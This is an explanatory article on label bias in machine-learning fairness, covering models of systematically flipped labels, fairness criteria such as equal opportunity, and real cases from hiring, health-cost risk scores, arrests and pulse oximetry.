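# Label bias: how systematically flipped labels make classifiers discriminate

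## What an ideal label is, and how an observed label can depart from it

Training data has label bias when its labels, the recorded answers from which a machine-learning system learns, are wrong more often, or wrong in a different direction, for one demographic group than for another. If a hospital has underdiagnosed one group of patients for years, or a firm has turned away qualified women, a system trained on their records will treat the missed diagnoses and the rejections as correct answers. Label bias is a problem in algorithmic fairness, the study of discrimination in automated decisions about jobs, loans, bail and medical care.

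Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are rules that take some facts about a person, called features, and return one of a fixed set of answers, most often yes or no. In supervised learning, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases, each of which pairs a person's features with a label, the answer on record. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) defines a classifier's accuracy as the probability that its prediction matches the label. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the most accurate rule predicts yes exactly when more than half of the people with those features have a positive label. The algorithm approximates that rule by searching for the one with the smallest error on the labels it has.

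Suppose a firm wants a classifier to screen job applicants and has files on 2,000 past applicants: 1,000 from group A, the advantaged group, and 1,000 from group B, the disadvantaged one. The features are the details in the files, such as schooling, test scores and years of experience. The label is the recruiters' verdict, qualified or unqualified. In each group, 400 applicants were actually qualified. The recruiters recognised all 400 in group A but only 280 in group B, and labelled the other 120 (30% of the 400) unqualified. They made no other mistakes.

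Group B's files therefore have 720 negative labels, of which 600 are right and 120 are wrong. The label column doesn't show which are wrong, and the learner gives all 720 the same weight when it adds up its errors. If a classifier accepts one of the 120 mislabeled files, the learner counts that correct decision as an error.

### Ideal and observed labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, write z for the ideal label and y for the observed label. The ideal label is the one a person would have received if group membership had played no part in the decision. The observed label is the one in the data. In the hiring example, z is positive for 800 applicants and y for 680. Engineers often call the observed labels "ground truth". Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, keep that phrase in quotation marks because labels reflect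 the disparities of the society that produced them.

Almost nobody has z outside a simulation. An employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about criminal justice, where a court would have to release all defendants to learn which ones would reoffend. Studies of COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants, instead use re-arrest within two years as a proxy.

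Labels can differ between groups without being biased. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a dataset that reflects this difference may contain no errors. Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, account for this in their definition of label bias, which requires a causal link from group to label that is "not warranted by ground truth". Their example is a dataset that uses suspensions to identify which schoolchildren misbehave, when schools suspend Black and Latinx children more readily than white children for similar behaviour.

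Wick and colleagues also separate faulty labels from a faulty sample. Learning theorists describe data with two ingredients: a distribution D, which governs who appears and with what features, and a labelling function f, which assigns each person a label. The firm's recruiters corrupted f but left D alone, since all 2,000 applicants are in the files with their features intact. If the recruiters had judged everyone correctly and a clerk had then lost many of the files on group B's qualified applicants, D would be faulty but every surviving label would be true. Each ingredient can be sound or faulty, which gives four possible regimes. Wick and colleagues complain that in much of the fairness literature, researchers draw conclusions as if both were sound, partly because they have no unbiased f to work with.

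Three years earlier, *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) set out a broader version of the idea, describing a decision as a passage through three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to decide, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. Nobody can observe these directly. The observed space holds recorded proxies for them, such as the number of years in a similar job, and the decision space holds the outcomes. Any claim that a procedure is fair rests on an assumption about how faithfully the observed space reproduces the construct space. One such assumption is that the two are nearly the same, which the paper calls "what you see is what you get". Friedler and colleagues were thinking mainly of features, and the ideal label applies the same idea to the answer the classifier learns to predict.

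### Label bias and random label noise

All large datasets contain some wrong labels, and most of the wrong ones have nothing to do with anyone's group. Suppose the firm's recruiters judged everybody correctly, but a typist entered 5% of all verdicts the wrong way round. In each group, 20 of the 400 qualified applicants would be recorded as unqualified, and 30 of the 600 unqualified applicants as qualified. The files would then contain 410 applicants labelled qualified in each group. This is random label noise, which makes the data less accurate but affects both groups equally. With the biased recruiters, the files contain 400 applicants labelled qualified in group A and 280 in group B.

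Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They use "label noise" for generic disagreement between the recorded and the intended label, which researchers have usually modelled as random flips, either uniform or at a rate that depends only on the class. They use "label bias" for systematic error associated with a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol. Errors that are more frequent for qualified than for unqualified applicants, but occur at the same rates in both groups, still count as noise.

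More data can average out random error but not systematic error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. A ruler gives a slightly different reading each time, but if the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating sites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do it more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles doesn't remove that error, which also distorts any comparison between men and women.

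Label bias does not require a prejudiced labeller. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast-density labels in mammography, gives the example of a less experienced radiologist at a medical centre that mainly serves one population. Even if the radiologist treats every patient alike, that population may have more wrong diagnoses in the pooled data.

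(The phrase "label bias" also has two unrelated meanings: in sequence models it names the weak ability of some step-by-step predictors to revise earlier decisions, a problem that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) covers, and in work on prompting, such as *Beyond Performance* (2024), it means a language model's tendency to favour certain answers whatever the input.)

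### Base rates, error rates and three fairness criteria

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. Both groups of applicants have a base rate of 40% on the ideal labels, but group B's drops to 28% on the observed labels while group A's stays at 40%.

A classifier's true positive rate is the share of positives that it predicts positive, here the share of qualified applicants it accepts. Its false positive rate is the share of negatives that it predicts positive, here the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. An invented classifier has the following results when its predictions are compared with the ideal labels.

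| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 380 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 30 of 600 | 90 of 600 |
| True positive rate | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 41% | 41% |

Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. This classifier satisfies it exactly, accepting 410 out of 1,000 in each group.

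Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups. The classifier misses this by 15 percentage points, since it rejects 20% of qualified applicants from group B and 5% of those from group A. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and also defines a stricter one, equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well. The classifier fails that too, since it accepts 15% of group B's unqualified applicants and 5% of group A's.

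The example shows a weakness that Hardt and colleagues saw in demographic parity. A firm can select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as it selects the same proportion of each. They also objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. A classifier that reproduced z exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it would satisfy equalised odds whatever the base rates. It would satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates were equal, as they are among these applicants. If 400 people had been qualified in one group and 300 in the other, it would have failed demographic parity.

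Both objections assume that the label is true. Hardt and colleagues refer to the "actual outcome", and their two criteria sort people by it before comparing groups. Demographic parity doesn't use labels. If the labels themselves are discriminatory, any criterion that relies on them becomes "either meaningless or downright misleading", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). That warning seems too strong for mild label bias, which would make the figures only slightly wrong, but it is broadly right.

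### Two meanings of "we're all equal"

Since z is hidden, any reasoning about it requires an assumption. The most common one is called "we're all equal", but people use that name for two different claims.

Friedler and colleagues introduced the equality assumption as an axiom about the construct space, under which the groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter. Wick and colleagues applied it to labels. In their simulated data, the ideal label z is statistically independent of group, so the groups have equal base rates. If the qualities in the construct space fully determine who is qualified, Friedler's version (taken as exact equality) implies Wick's. The reverse does not hold, because two groups can have the same base rate but different distributions of those qualities.

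In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) call equal base rates "statistical parity" and use "we're all equal" to mean that, once a person's features are known, group membership gives no further information about the ideal label. For example, two applicants with the same past experience should have the same chance of a job, whatever their race. Favier and colleagues accept that groups may still differ overall if the features that matter are more common in one of them.

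Favier's condition and equal base rates can each hold without the other, as a variant of the hiring example shows. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, experience is the only feature, and 60% of experienced and 20% of inexperienced applicants are qualified in both groups. If 500 of group A's applicants are experienced, 300 of those and 100 of the others are qualified, a base rate of 40%. If only 250 of group B's are experienced, 150 of those and 150 of the others are qualified, a base rate of 30%. Favier's condition holds even though the base rates differ. Now suppose that 400 of group B's applicants are qualified, with the same number experienced as before. The base rates are then equal, but Favier's condition fails because at some level of experience group B's applicants must be likelier to be qualified than group A's.

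Calling one assumption "equal base rates" and the other "ideal labels independent of group given the features" avoids the confusion. The original hiring example has equal base rates by construction. Whether its ideal labels are also independent of group given the features depends on what the files contain. Neither assumption can be safely made in every setting, and Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply where the groups truly differ.

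### The judgement behind an ideal label

In the hiring example, 400 applicants in group B are qualified by assumption, but a real firm would first have to define "qualified". Barocas and colleagues observe that the quantity a classifier predicts is often a construct invented for the problem at hand. Creditworthiness, for instance, exists only in relation to the business of lending. A firm that wants "good employees" could measure them by performance reviews or by sales, but its labels would then reflect the prejudices of managers or customers, respectively.

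Even if a measurement is accurate, someone has to choose what to measure. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people roughly agree on which messages are spam, but not on which employees are good. It gives the example of a city where poorer people rarely live in the centre and have to travel further to work. An employer there who counts punctuality as part of the job will probably give more of the poorer employees low ratings, even if the employer records every late arrival correctly. Whether those labels are biased depends on whether punctuality should count.

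The ideal label also depends on timing. Friedler and colleagues imagine a college that admits students on their abilities when they apply, another that looks for potential at birth, and a third that asks what applicants would be like if their class backgrounds had been equal. Each college has a different ideal label for the same person. They also allow a reading of "we're all equal" in which the groups do differ, for reasons outside anyone's control, but the decision-maker should act as if they didn't.

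The choice of ideal label changes how much label bias one finds in the same files. Suppose 400 of group B's applicants could do the job today, and 500 could have done it with the schooling that group A received. The recruiters passed 280, all of them qualified by either standard. They therefore missed 30% of group B's qualified applicants by the first standard and 44% by the second.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction that could have been different. In one of their examples, which doesn't involve data about people, a classifier that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. After researchers relabelled the same pixels with 5 coarser types, a new classifier reached 92%. Which labels are right depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know. Label errors are still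 real once a standard is set. Once the firm has settled that "qualified" means able to do the job today, the recruiters were wrong about 120 people, all in one group. But any charge of label bias presupposes such a standard, and the data cannot supply it.

Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes over how to measure an agreed concept from disputes over which concept to use. A firm can test whether interview scores track knowledge of the job. Whether hiring should depend on present knowledge or potential at birth is a question of values. Jacobs and Wallach would rather people debate that question as a matter of values than settle it indirectly through mathematics, which the people most affected by the system are least likely to be able to follow.

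## The flipping model and its variants

Researchers usually model label bias as a random process that produces each observed label by either copying the ideal label or flipping it. The models differ mainly in whose labels get flipped.

### The flip variable and the linear relation

Favier and colleagues give each person a hidden yes-or-no variable that determines whether their observed label is the opposite of their ideal label. The chance of a flip depends only on the person's ideal label and group. Among group B's qualified applicants, someone with ten years' experience and a glowing reference is therefore as likely to be mislabelled as someone who only just meets the standard. The flips change only the labels. Favier and colleagues concede that real bias may not work this way, but make the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable.

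For each group, let ν be the share of ideally positive members whose observed label is negative, and μ the share of ideally negative members whose observed label is positive.

Now take all the members of one group who have the same features x. Let p(x) be the share of them with a positive ideal label, and q(x) the share with a positive observed label. There are two ways to end up with a positive observed label: a positive ideal label can survive, or a negative one can flip. The first accounts for a share (1 − ν) · p(x), the second for a share μ · (1 − p(x)). Together they give

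q(x) = (1 − ν) · p(x) + μ · (1 − p(x)) = μ + (1 − ν − μ) · p(x).

Because ν and μ are the same for everyone in a group, this is a straight line, and each group has its own. The line runs from μ, for people who are certainly negative, to 1 − ν, for people who are certainly positive.

In the hiring example, group B has ν = 0.3 and μ = 0, so its line is q(x) = 0.7 · p(x). If 90% of the applicants with certain files are qualified, 63% of them have a positive label. For files where half are qualified, the figure is 35%. Group A has no flips, so its observed and ideal probabilities are equal. Since every probability in group B shrinks by the same factor, the average does too: 0.7 × 40% = 28%, the recorded base rate. (If each of the 400 labels flips independently, 120 is only the expected number of errors. The actual count would typically differ from it by nine or so.)

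The slope, 1 − ν − μ, measures how much information the observed labels retain about the ideal ones. If ν + μ is less than 1, people with a higher ideal probability also have a higher observed probability, so the flips preserve the ranking within the group. If the sum is exactly 1, the line is flat and the labels can't be used to tell the group's members apart. If it is more than 1, the ranking is reversed.

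Flipping can also produce a visible pattern in the observed data. Favier and colleagues construct a small dataset of men and women with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. The men's rates of positive labels are 0%, 75% and 100%, and the women's are 0%, 50% and 67%. Each of the women's rates is two-thirds of the men's rate for the same degree. If the ideal label is independent of sex given the degree, flipping a third of the women's positive labels at each degree level would produce these rates.

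Leaving aside the upside-down case, the same flips can't explain the data if the two sexes have equal ideal base rates. The men's rates run from 0% to 100%, so none of their labels can have flipped, and their ideal base rate must be the observed 71%. Among women with doctorates, 67% have positive labels, so at most a third of women's positive labels can have flipped. Women's observed base rate is 27%, and undoing the largest possible flip raises it to only 41%. Whether this kind of label bias could explain the data therefore depends on which of the two equality assumptions one makes.

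### Which group's labels flip, and in which direction

The full model has four flip rates, one for each combination of group and flip direction. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) expresses each rate as a rule in a probabilistic logic programming language, where deleting a rule sets its rate to zero. Most other models in the literature set some of the four rates to zero.

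Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, allow only one kind of flip. Each positive label in group B flips to negative with probability ν, independently of the others, and group A's labels are all correct. The hiring example follows this model. Blum and Stangl have in mind a hiring manager or committee whose past résumé scores become the training data.

They also make the strong assumption that, measured against the ideal labels, the best possible classifier errs on a fixed share η of people, spread evenly over each group, because the features don't settle who is qualified. For example, let η be 25% and let that classifier accept 300 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. Then 225 of those 300 are qualified, and so are 175 of the other 700, which makes 400. The ideal labels correctly mark the 175 as qualified, but these applicants' features don't show it. Every accepted applicant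 has a 75% chance of being qualified, and every rejected applicant has a 25% chance. The biased flips come afterwards and are equally likely for all 400 qualified applicants in group B, so the chances of a positive label there fall to 52.5% and 17.5%. In this artificial setting, Blum and Stangl could prove when a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier.

Their most general version allows people to be missing from the data before any labels are flipped. If half of group B's 400 qualified applicants never reached the firm's files and recruiters then wrongly labeled 30% of the remaining 200 as negative, group B would have 140 positive labels among 800 files, a recorded base rate of 17.5%.

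The opposite arrangement can arise in criminal justice. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) study risk scores that use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending. They assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they didn't commit and that black defendants' records are correct. The only wrong labels then belong to white "hidden recidivists", who reoffend without being caught. Because re-arrest is the unfavourable label, these defendants correspond to group A's unqualified applicants who are recorded as "qualified" in the hiring example. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible and use them to simplify the algebra. They suggest interpreting the flip rate as the share of white reoffenders who escape arrest minus the share of black reoffenders who do.

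In Wick and colleagues' model, both groups have label errors. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compares the three models, describes this one as symmetric, with group A's negatives turning positive at the same rate as group B's positives turn negative. The table applies a 30% flip rate to the hiring example under each model, treating the flips as uniform within each group.

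| Model | Group A's 600 unqualified | Group B's 400 qualified | Recorded base rate, A | Recorded base rate, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blum and Stangl | no errors | 120 labelled unqualified | 40% | 28% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 180 labelled qualified | no errors | 58% | 40% |
| Wick and colleagues | 180 labelled qualified | 120 labelled unqualified | 58% | 28% |

The same flipping rate produces gaps of 12, 18 or 30 percentage points depending on the model, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model it belongs to. One also can't reliably infer the model from the gap. If 20% of group A's unqualified applicants had been labeled qualified, the recorded base rates would be 52% for group A and 40% for group B. This is the same 12-point gap as in the original example, even though every label in group B is correct.

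### A penalty on a score

Many labels begin as numbers. An examiner gives a mark, and everyone above the pass mark passes. Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, build a generator of synthetic data that distorts such quantities before they become labels. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, adapt it to real datasets that contain a score S, and compute a biased score as

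biased score = S − β · (half the range of S) + noise,

where β is between 0 and 1. Only the disadvantaged group suffers the penalty, but everyone gets the noise, which follows a normal distribution. The biased label is positive if the biased score clears the threshold.

Suppose the recruiters' scores run from 0 to 100, applicants need more than 60, and β is 0.1. Group B's members then lose 5 points each. Without noise, those who deserved between 60 and 65 all fail, and those who deserved more than 65 still pass. If 120 of group B's 400 qualified applicants fall in that band, the recorded base rate is 28%, as before. But the 120 are now the weakest of the qualified applicants rather than a random selection.

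With noise, the chance of wrongly failing falls gradually across the edge of the band. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, a group B applicant who deserved 63 has about a 66% chance of failing, compared with 16% for one who deserved 70 and 0.1% for one who deserved 80. A group A applicant who deserved 63 has a 27% chance of failing. Noise can also lift applicants who should have failed over the threshold, so all four flip rates are above zero.

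What the penalty means depends on where it is applied. Baumann and colleagues separate historical bias, which alters the thing being measured, from measurement bias, which alters only the record of it. The two look much alike in the data. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), which uses their framework to simulate lending, represents historical bias by lowering the disadvantaged group's underlying score, and calls the resulting label the ground truth. Someone who defines the ideal label as how applicants would have fared without that history would call the same label biased.

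### A labeller who tries to be accurate

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) model a labeller who intends to be accurate but has a bias, possibly an unconscious one. For each set of features x, the labeller gives a positive label with some probability q(x). Many choices of q(x) would produce the same overall bias, for example a positive rate in group B that is 6 points below the rate for all applicants. Jiang and Nachum assume that the labeller uses the one closest to the ideal probabilities p(x).

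They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a yes-or-no label it equals

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This divergence is zero when q equals p, and a change of a given size produces a larger divergence when the original probability was near certain. Lowering a probability by 29 points gives a divergence of 0.78 if it starts at 99%, but only 0.18 if it starts at 50%. A labeller who has to show a certain amount of bias while losing as little accuracy as possible will therefore put most of it into cases where the answer was in doubt.

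Minimising the average divergence for a fixed amount of bias is a textbook problem. For each x, one minimises the divergence plus a term λ · c · q, where c is the weight of that person's positive label in the measure of bias, and λ is a number that sets how strong the bias is. Taking the derivative with respect to q and setting it to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(−λc) · p/(1 − p).

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of a positive label, so the labeller multiplies the ideal odds by an exponential factor. If there are several fairness criteria, the exponent is a sum with one term for each. If the criterion is demographic parity and the groups are the same size, c is 1 for everyone in group B and −1 for everyone in group A. The labeller then multiplies all of group B's odds by e^(−λ) and all of group A's by the inverse. A labeller biased against group B thus also favours group A, because splitting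 the distortion between the groups reduces accuracy less than putting it all on one. If the criterion is equal opportunity, c also depends on the ideal probability, so the factor varies within a group.

Jiang and Nachum say that another measure of closeness could replace the KL divergence, which they chose because it leads to a closed formula. The exact exponential shape is therefore less well supported than the general picture of a well-meaning labeller, which seems reasonable for many recruiters and doctors. The shape is also convenient because it gives a constant factor on the odds, which weights on the training examples can cancel without changing any labels. Favier and colleagues derived such a factor for selection bias too.

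The labeller model and the score penalty are also more alike than they look. If the part of a score that the features don't predict follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, then subtracting a fixed penalty from everyone's score in a group multiplies their odds of a positive label by a fixed factor. Unlike the labeller model, the penalty doesn't change group A's scores.

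### Uniform and borderline flips

The flip-rate models spread errors evenly over a group's qualified members, while the score penalty and the labeller model concentrate them on borderline cases. The next table compares a uniform flip rate of 30% in group B with a labeller who halves the group's odds of a positive label. Both lower a 50% chance by about the same amount.

| Share of applicants with these features who are qualified | Share labelled qualified, uniform flips | Share labelled qualified, halved odds |
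| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 63% | 82% |
| 50% | 35% | 33% |
| 10% | 7% | 5% |

Under uniform flips, the applicants with the best files lose the most percentage points, while with halved odds they lose almost nothing. Halved odds seem more plausible for a recruiter who reads each file and rates group B's members slightly lower than they deserve. Uniform flips fit a process that doesn't depend on what is in the file, such as a recruiter throwing out three in ten of group B's good applications unread.

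Flips can also depend on a person's features. Wick and colleagues allow this in the rule that generates biased labels for their simulations, and Fogliato and colleagues let the flip rate vary with features in any way. In the hiring example, all 120 errors might affect applicants from one district, where 200 of group B's 400 qualified applicants live. The flip rate would then be 60% in that district and zero elsewhere, but still 30% for the whole group.

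Fogliato and colleagues show that the effect of flipped labels can depend heavily on whose labels are flipped. They measure how well COMPAS ranks white defendants by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Judged by re-arrests, this probability is about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. If 12% of white defendants reoffended without being re-arrested, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The low end applies if they are the lowest-scoring of the defendants without a re-arrest, and the high end if they are the highest-scoring. The data alone cannot rule out either extreme. Assuming that the flip rate is constant within each group narrows the range, but that assumption is the one in doubt.

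### What the difference means for repair

Uniform flips are the easiest to undo. The 280 qualified applicants in group B who kept their positive labels are a random sample of the 400, so they are still representative of the group's qualified applicants, and only their number is wrong. Dividing each of the group's observed probabilities by 0.7 gives the ideal ones. For a firm that wants to accept anyone more likely than not to be qualified, this amounts to lowering the cut-off for group B from 50% to 35%. Favier and colleagues point out that the correction never changes the order within a group, so it always affects decisions in the same way as a separate threshold for each group. With flips in both directions, the correction also has to divide by the slope of the line. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds that division into the loss function, the measure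 of error that training minimises.

If a score penalty flips the labels of borderline applicants, the 280 who keep their positive labels are the strongest of the 400 who are qualified, so a learner sees few positive examples of merely adequate applicants. If the labeller instead halved the odds, the order within group B is preserved, and the right cut-off is 33%, close to the 35% for uniform flips. A firm that sets its bar near a 50% chance of being qualified would therefore lose little by choosing the wrong model, but a firm with a higher bar would lose more. For example, if 63% of applicants with certain files have positive labels, the uniform correction estimates that 90% are qualified, but if the labeller halved the odds, the share is 77%. If 82% have positive labels, the uniform correction gives 117%, which is impossible and so a clear sign that the flips were not uniform at that rate.

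When flips depend on particular features, any correction that treats the group as a whole can fail. Suppose one group B applicant comes from the district where all the errors occurred and has an 80% chance of being qualified, while another comes from elsewhere and has a 40% chance. Their observed probabilities are 32% and 40%, so the applicant less likely to be qualified ranks higher. The group-wide correction divides both by 0.7, which gives 46% and 57%. The firm would accept the applicant from elsewhere and still reject the one from the district. A separate correction for each district would work if the files record the district and someone knows the flip rate there.

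The flip rates are hard to learn from the biased data, even if the flips are uniform and the ideal labels are independent of group given the features. Suppose that, for applicants with the same features, group B's observed probability of a positive label is always 0.7 times group A's, and that group A's is never above 90%. The data fit perfectly if none of group A's positive labels were flipped and 30% of group B's were. They fit just as well if the rates were 10% and 37%, since 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Adriaensen and colleagues note that training a classifier and estimating the flip rates together has no unique best solution, and that some of the equally good solutions may be biased classifiers. They instead take the rates from outside knowledge or from a small subset of cases that have both a biased and an unbiased label.

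The firm could create such a subset by judging some of its old files again, this time fairly. If it drew 120 of group B's 720 negative files at random, it would expect to find about 20 mistakes. Those would be enough for a rough estimate of the flip rate, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether the mistakes cluster near the pass mark or in one district.

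## Where flipped labels come from in real data

### Hiring decisions

A firm can estimate its own flip rate by reassessing old application files, but outsiders rarely see them. Economists get around this with correspondence studies, in which they send fictitious applications to real vacancies and assign the names at random. A consistent difference in the replies must then come from how employers react to the names.

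For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They picked up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. A computer drew the schooling and work history independently of the name. Within 30 days, employers phoned, emailed or texted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

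This gives a flip rate if the ideal label is defined as the reply the same application would have received under a white name. If no employer favoured Black names, about 8% of the Black applicants' positive labels were flipped to negative (2.1 out of 25.1). If some employers did, 8% is the net figure and the number of harmful flips is higher. The 8% figure is far below the 30% in the hiring example.

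Other experiments imply higher flip rates. Kline and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, which implies a flip rate of 26%. They also cite two recent experiments with gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points, close to their own. The implied flip rates are still higher, at about 15% and 19%, because callbacks were rarer overall, so a similar gap is a larger share of the positive labels.

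The flip rate also varies a lot between employers. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. Most companies discriminated mildly, while the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. Gaps tended to be larger in sectors where staff deal with customers, and much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a central office. A national average would therefore be the wrong flip rate for most firms, and a classifier trained on one firm's records learns from that firm's errors.

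Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. If all the companies' records were pooled, these biases would roughly cancel in the overall callback rates, although many individual labels would still be wrong because of the applicant's sex.

This matters for how one defines label bias. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formal test, which in the notation used here is

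P(y = z | group B) ≠ P(y = z | group A).

Under the formula, labels are biased when the share of correct labels differs between the groups. The original hiring example meets this condition, with 88% correct labels in group B and 100% in group A. If the recruiters had also passed 120 of group A's unqualified applicants, both groups would have 88% correct labels. There would be no label bias under the formula, even though all 240 errors favour group A. Li and colleagues' verbal definition, a systematic mismatch whose nature differs across groups, does cover this case; the formula is narrower because it ignores the direction of the errors.

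A flip describes callbacks well because the label has only two values. The experiment is weaker evidence about who gets hired, because it covers only the first contact for entry-level jobs. Kline and colleagues note that such studies can miss bias at later stages or among applicants with other levels of qualification. The experiment also can't identify which rejected applicants would have done the job well, but it does establish that race changes some of the decisions that firms later store as data.

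### Health costs as a label for health need

Sometimes nobody has recorded the quality of interest, so developers use a stand-in label. Li and colleagues call the mismatch between the two a "construct gap". It often arises because an organisation already holds detailed data that it collected for another purpose. Insurance claims, for example, are detailed because payments depend on them.

The best-known case comes from American health care. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, and many health systems use commercial risk scores to decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used risk score algorithm. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, although the ideal label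 was how much care the patient needed.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This mismatch arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) attributes the difference in spending to unequal access, with white people more likely to seek treatment and therefore having higher medical costs than equally sick people from racial minorities. Even accurately recorded costs can therefore be a biased measure of need.

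Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stays fixed, Black patients were getting about 18 places in every 100, 62% fewer than the 46 or 47 they should have had. The roughly 29 places they lost went to patients who needed them less. With a fixed number of places, every patient wrongly left out makes room for one wrongly let in. Blum and Stangl's model flips only group B's positive labels, so it has no counterpart to wrongly letting patients in.

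The 62% is a loss in the algorithm's selections, not a flip rate in the training data. The training data had no flips because the label was an amount of money, and a flip appears only after someone sets a cut-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending on Black patients is 20% lower than spending on equally sick white patients, and that the programme takes everyone who costs more than $9,000 a year. A Black patient then has to be as sick as a white patient who costs more than $11,250. As under a score penalty, the gap affects only some patients, here the Black patients who are as sick as white patients costing between $9,000 and $11,250. Moving the cut-off changes who is affected.

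Checking the predictions against recorded costs would not have exposed the problem. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) points out, the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the scores with data on illness, which the algorithm was not designed to predict.

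The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they then tried a label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%. Because the main change was to the label, this is unusually direct evidence that the original label caused the bias.

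### Offences and illnesses that go unrecorded

Re-arrest, the usual stand-in for reoffending, depends on the police, who don't watch everyone equally. Ceccon and colleagues note that policing tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 400 reoffend. Officers catch 300 of the 400 in the heavily policed group and 220 in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 22%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. The heavily policed group has fewer wrong labels, 100 against 180, but looks more dangerous. It is harmed by errors that benefit the other group, so an auditor who tried to find the harmed group by looking for the most wrong labels would pick the wrong one.

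Those numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Economists can measure bias in hiring by sending employers matched résumés and comparing callbacks, but researchers can't stage matched crimes to measure bias in arrests, so estimates of the gap rest on outside information or sensitivity analysis. The argument that arrest labels are biased seems sound about the direction of the error, but it provides much less information about the size than the callback evidence does.

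In medicine, most of the unrecorded cases are in the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues name two causes of underdiagnosis: substandard care and barriers that keep vulnerable people from seeing doctors. A file with no diagnosis may belong to a healthy person or to a sick person whom nobody examined properly. Since a diagnosis usually leads to treatment, a patient whose illness was missed is like a qualified applicant whom the recruiters turned down.

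Pulse oximeters clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Their errors are well measured because a laboratory can check the estimate against a blood sample. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which oximeters missed low oxygen roughly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The label measures the right thing, but the instrument makes larger errors for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on such readings to adjust ventilators could adjust them wrongly, or too late, for Black patients.

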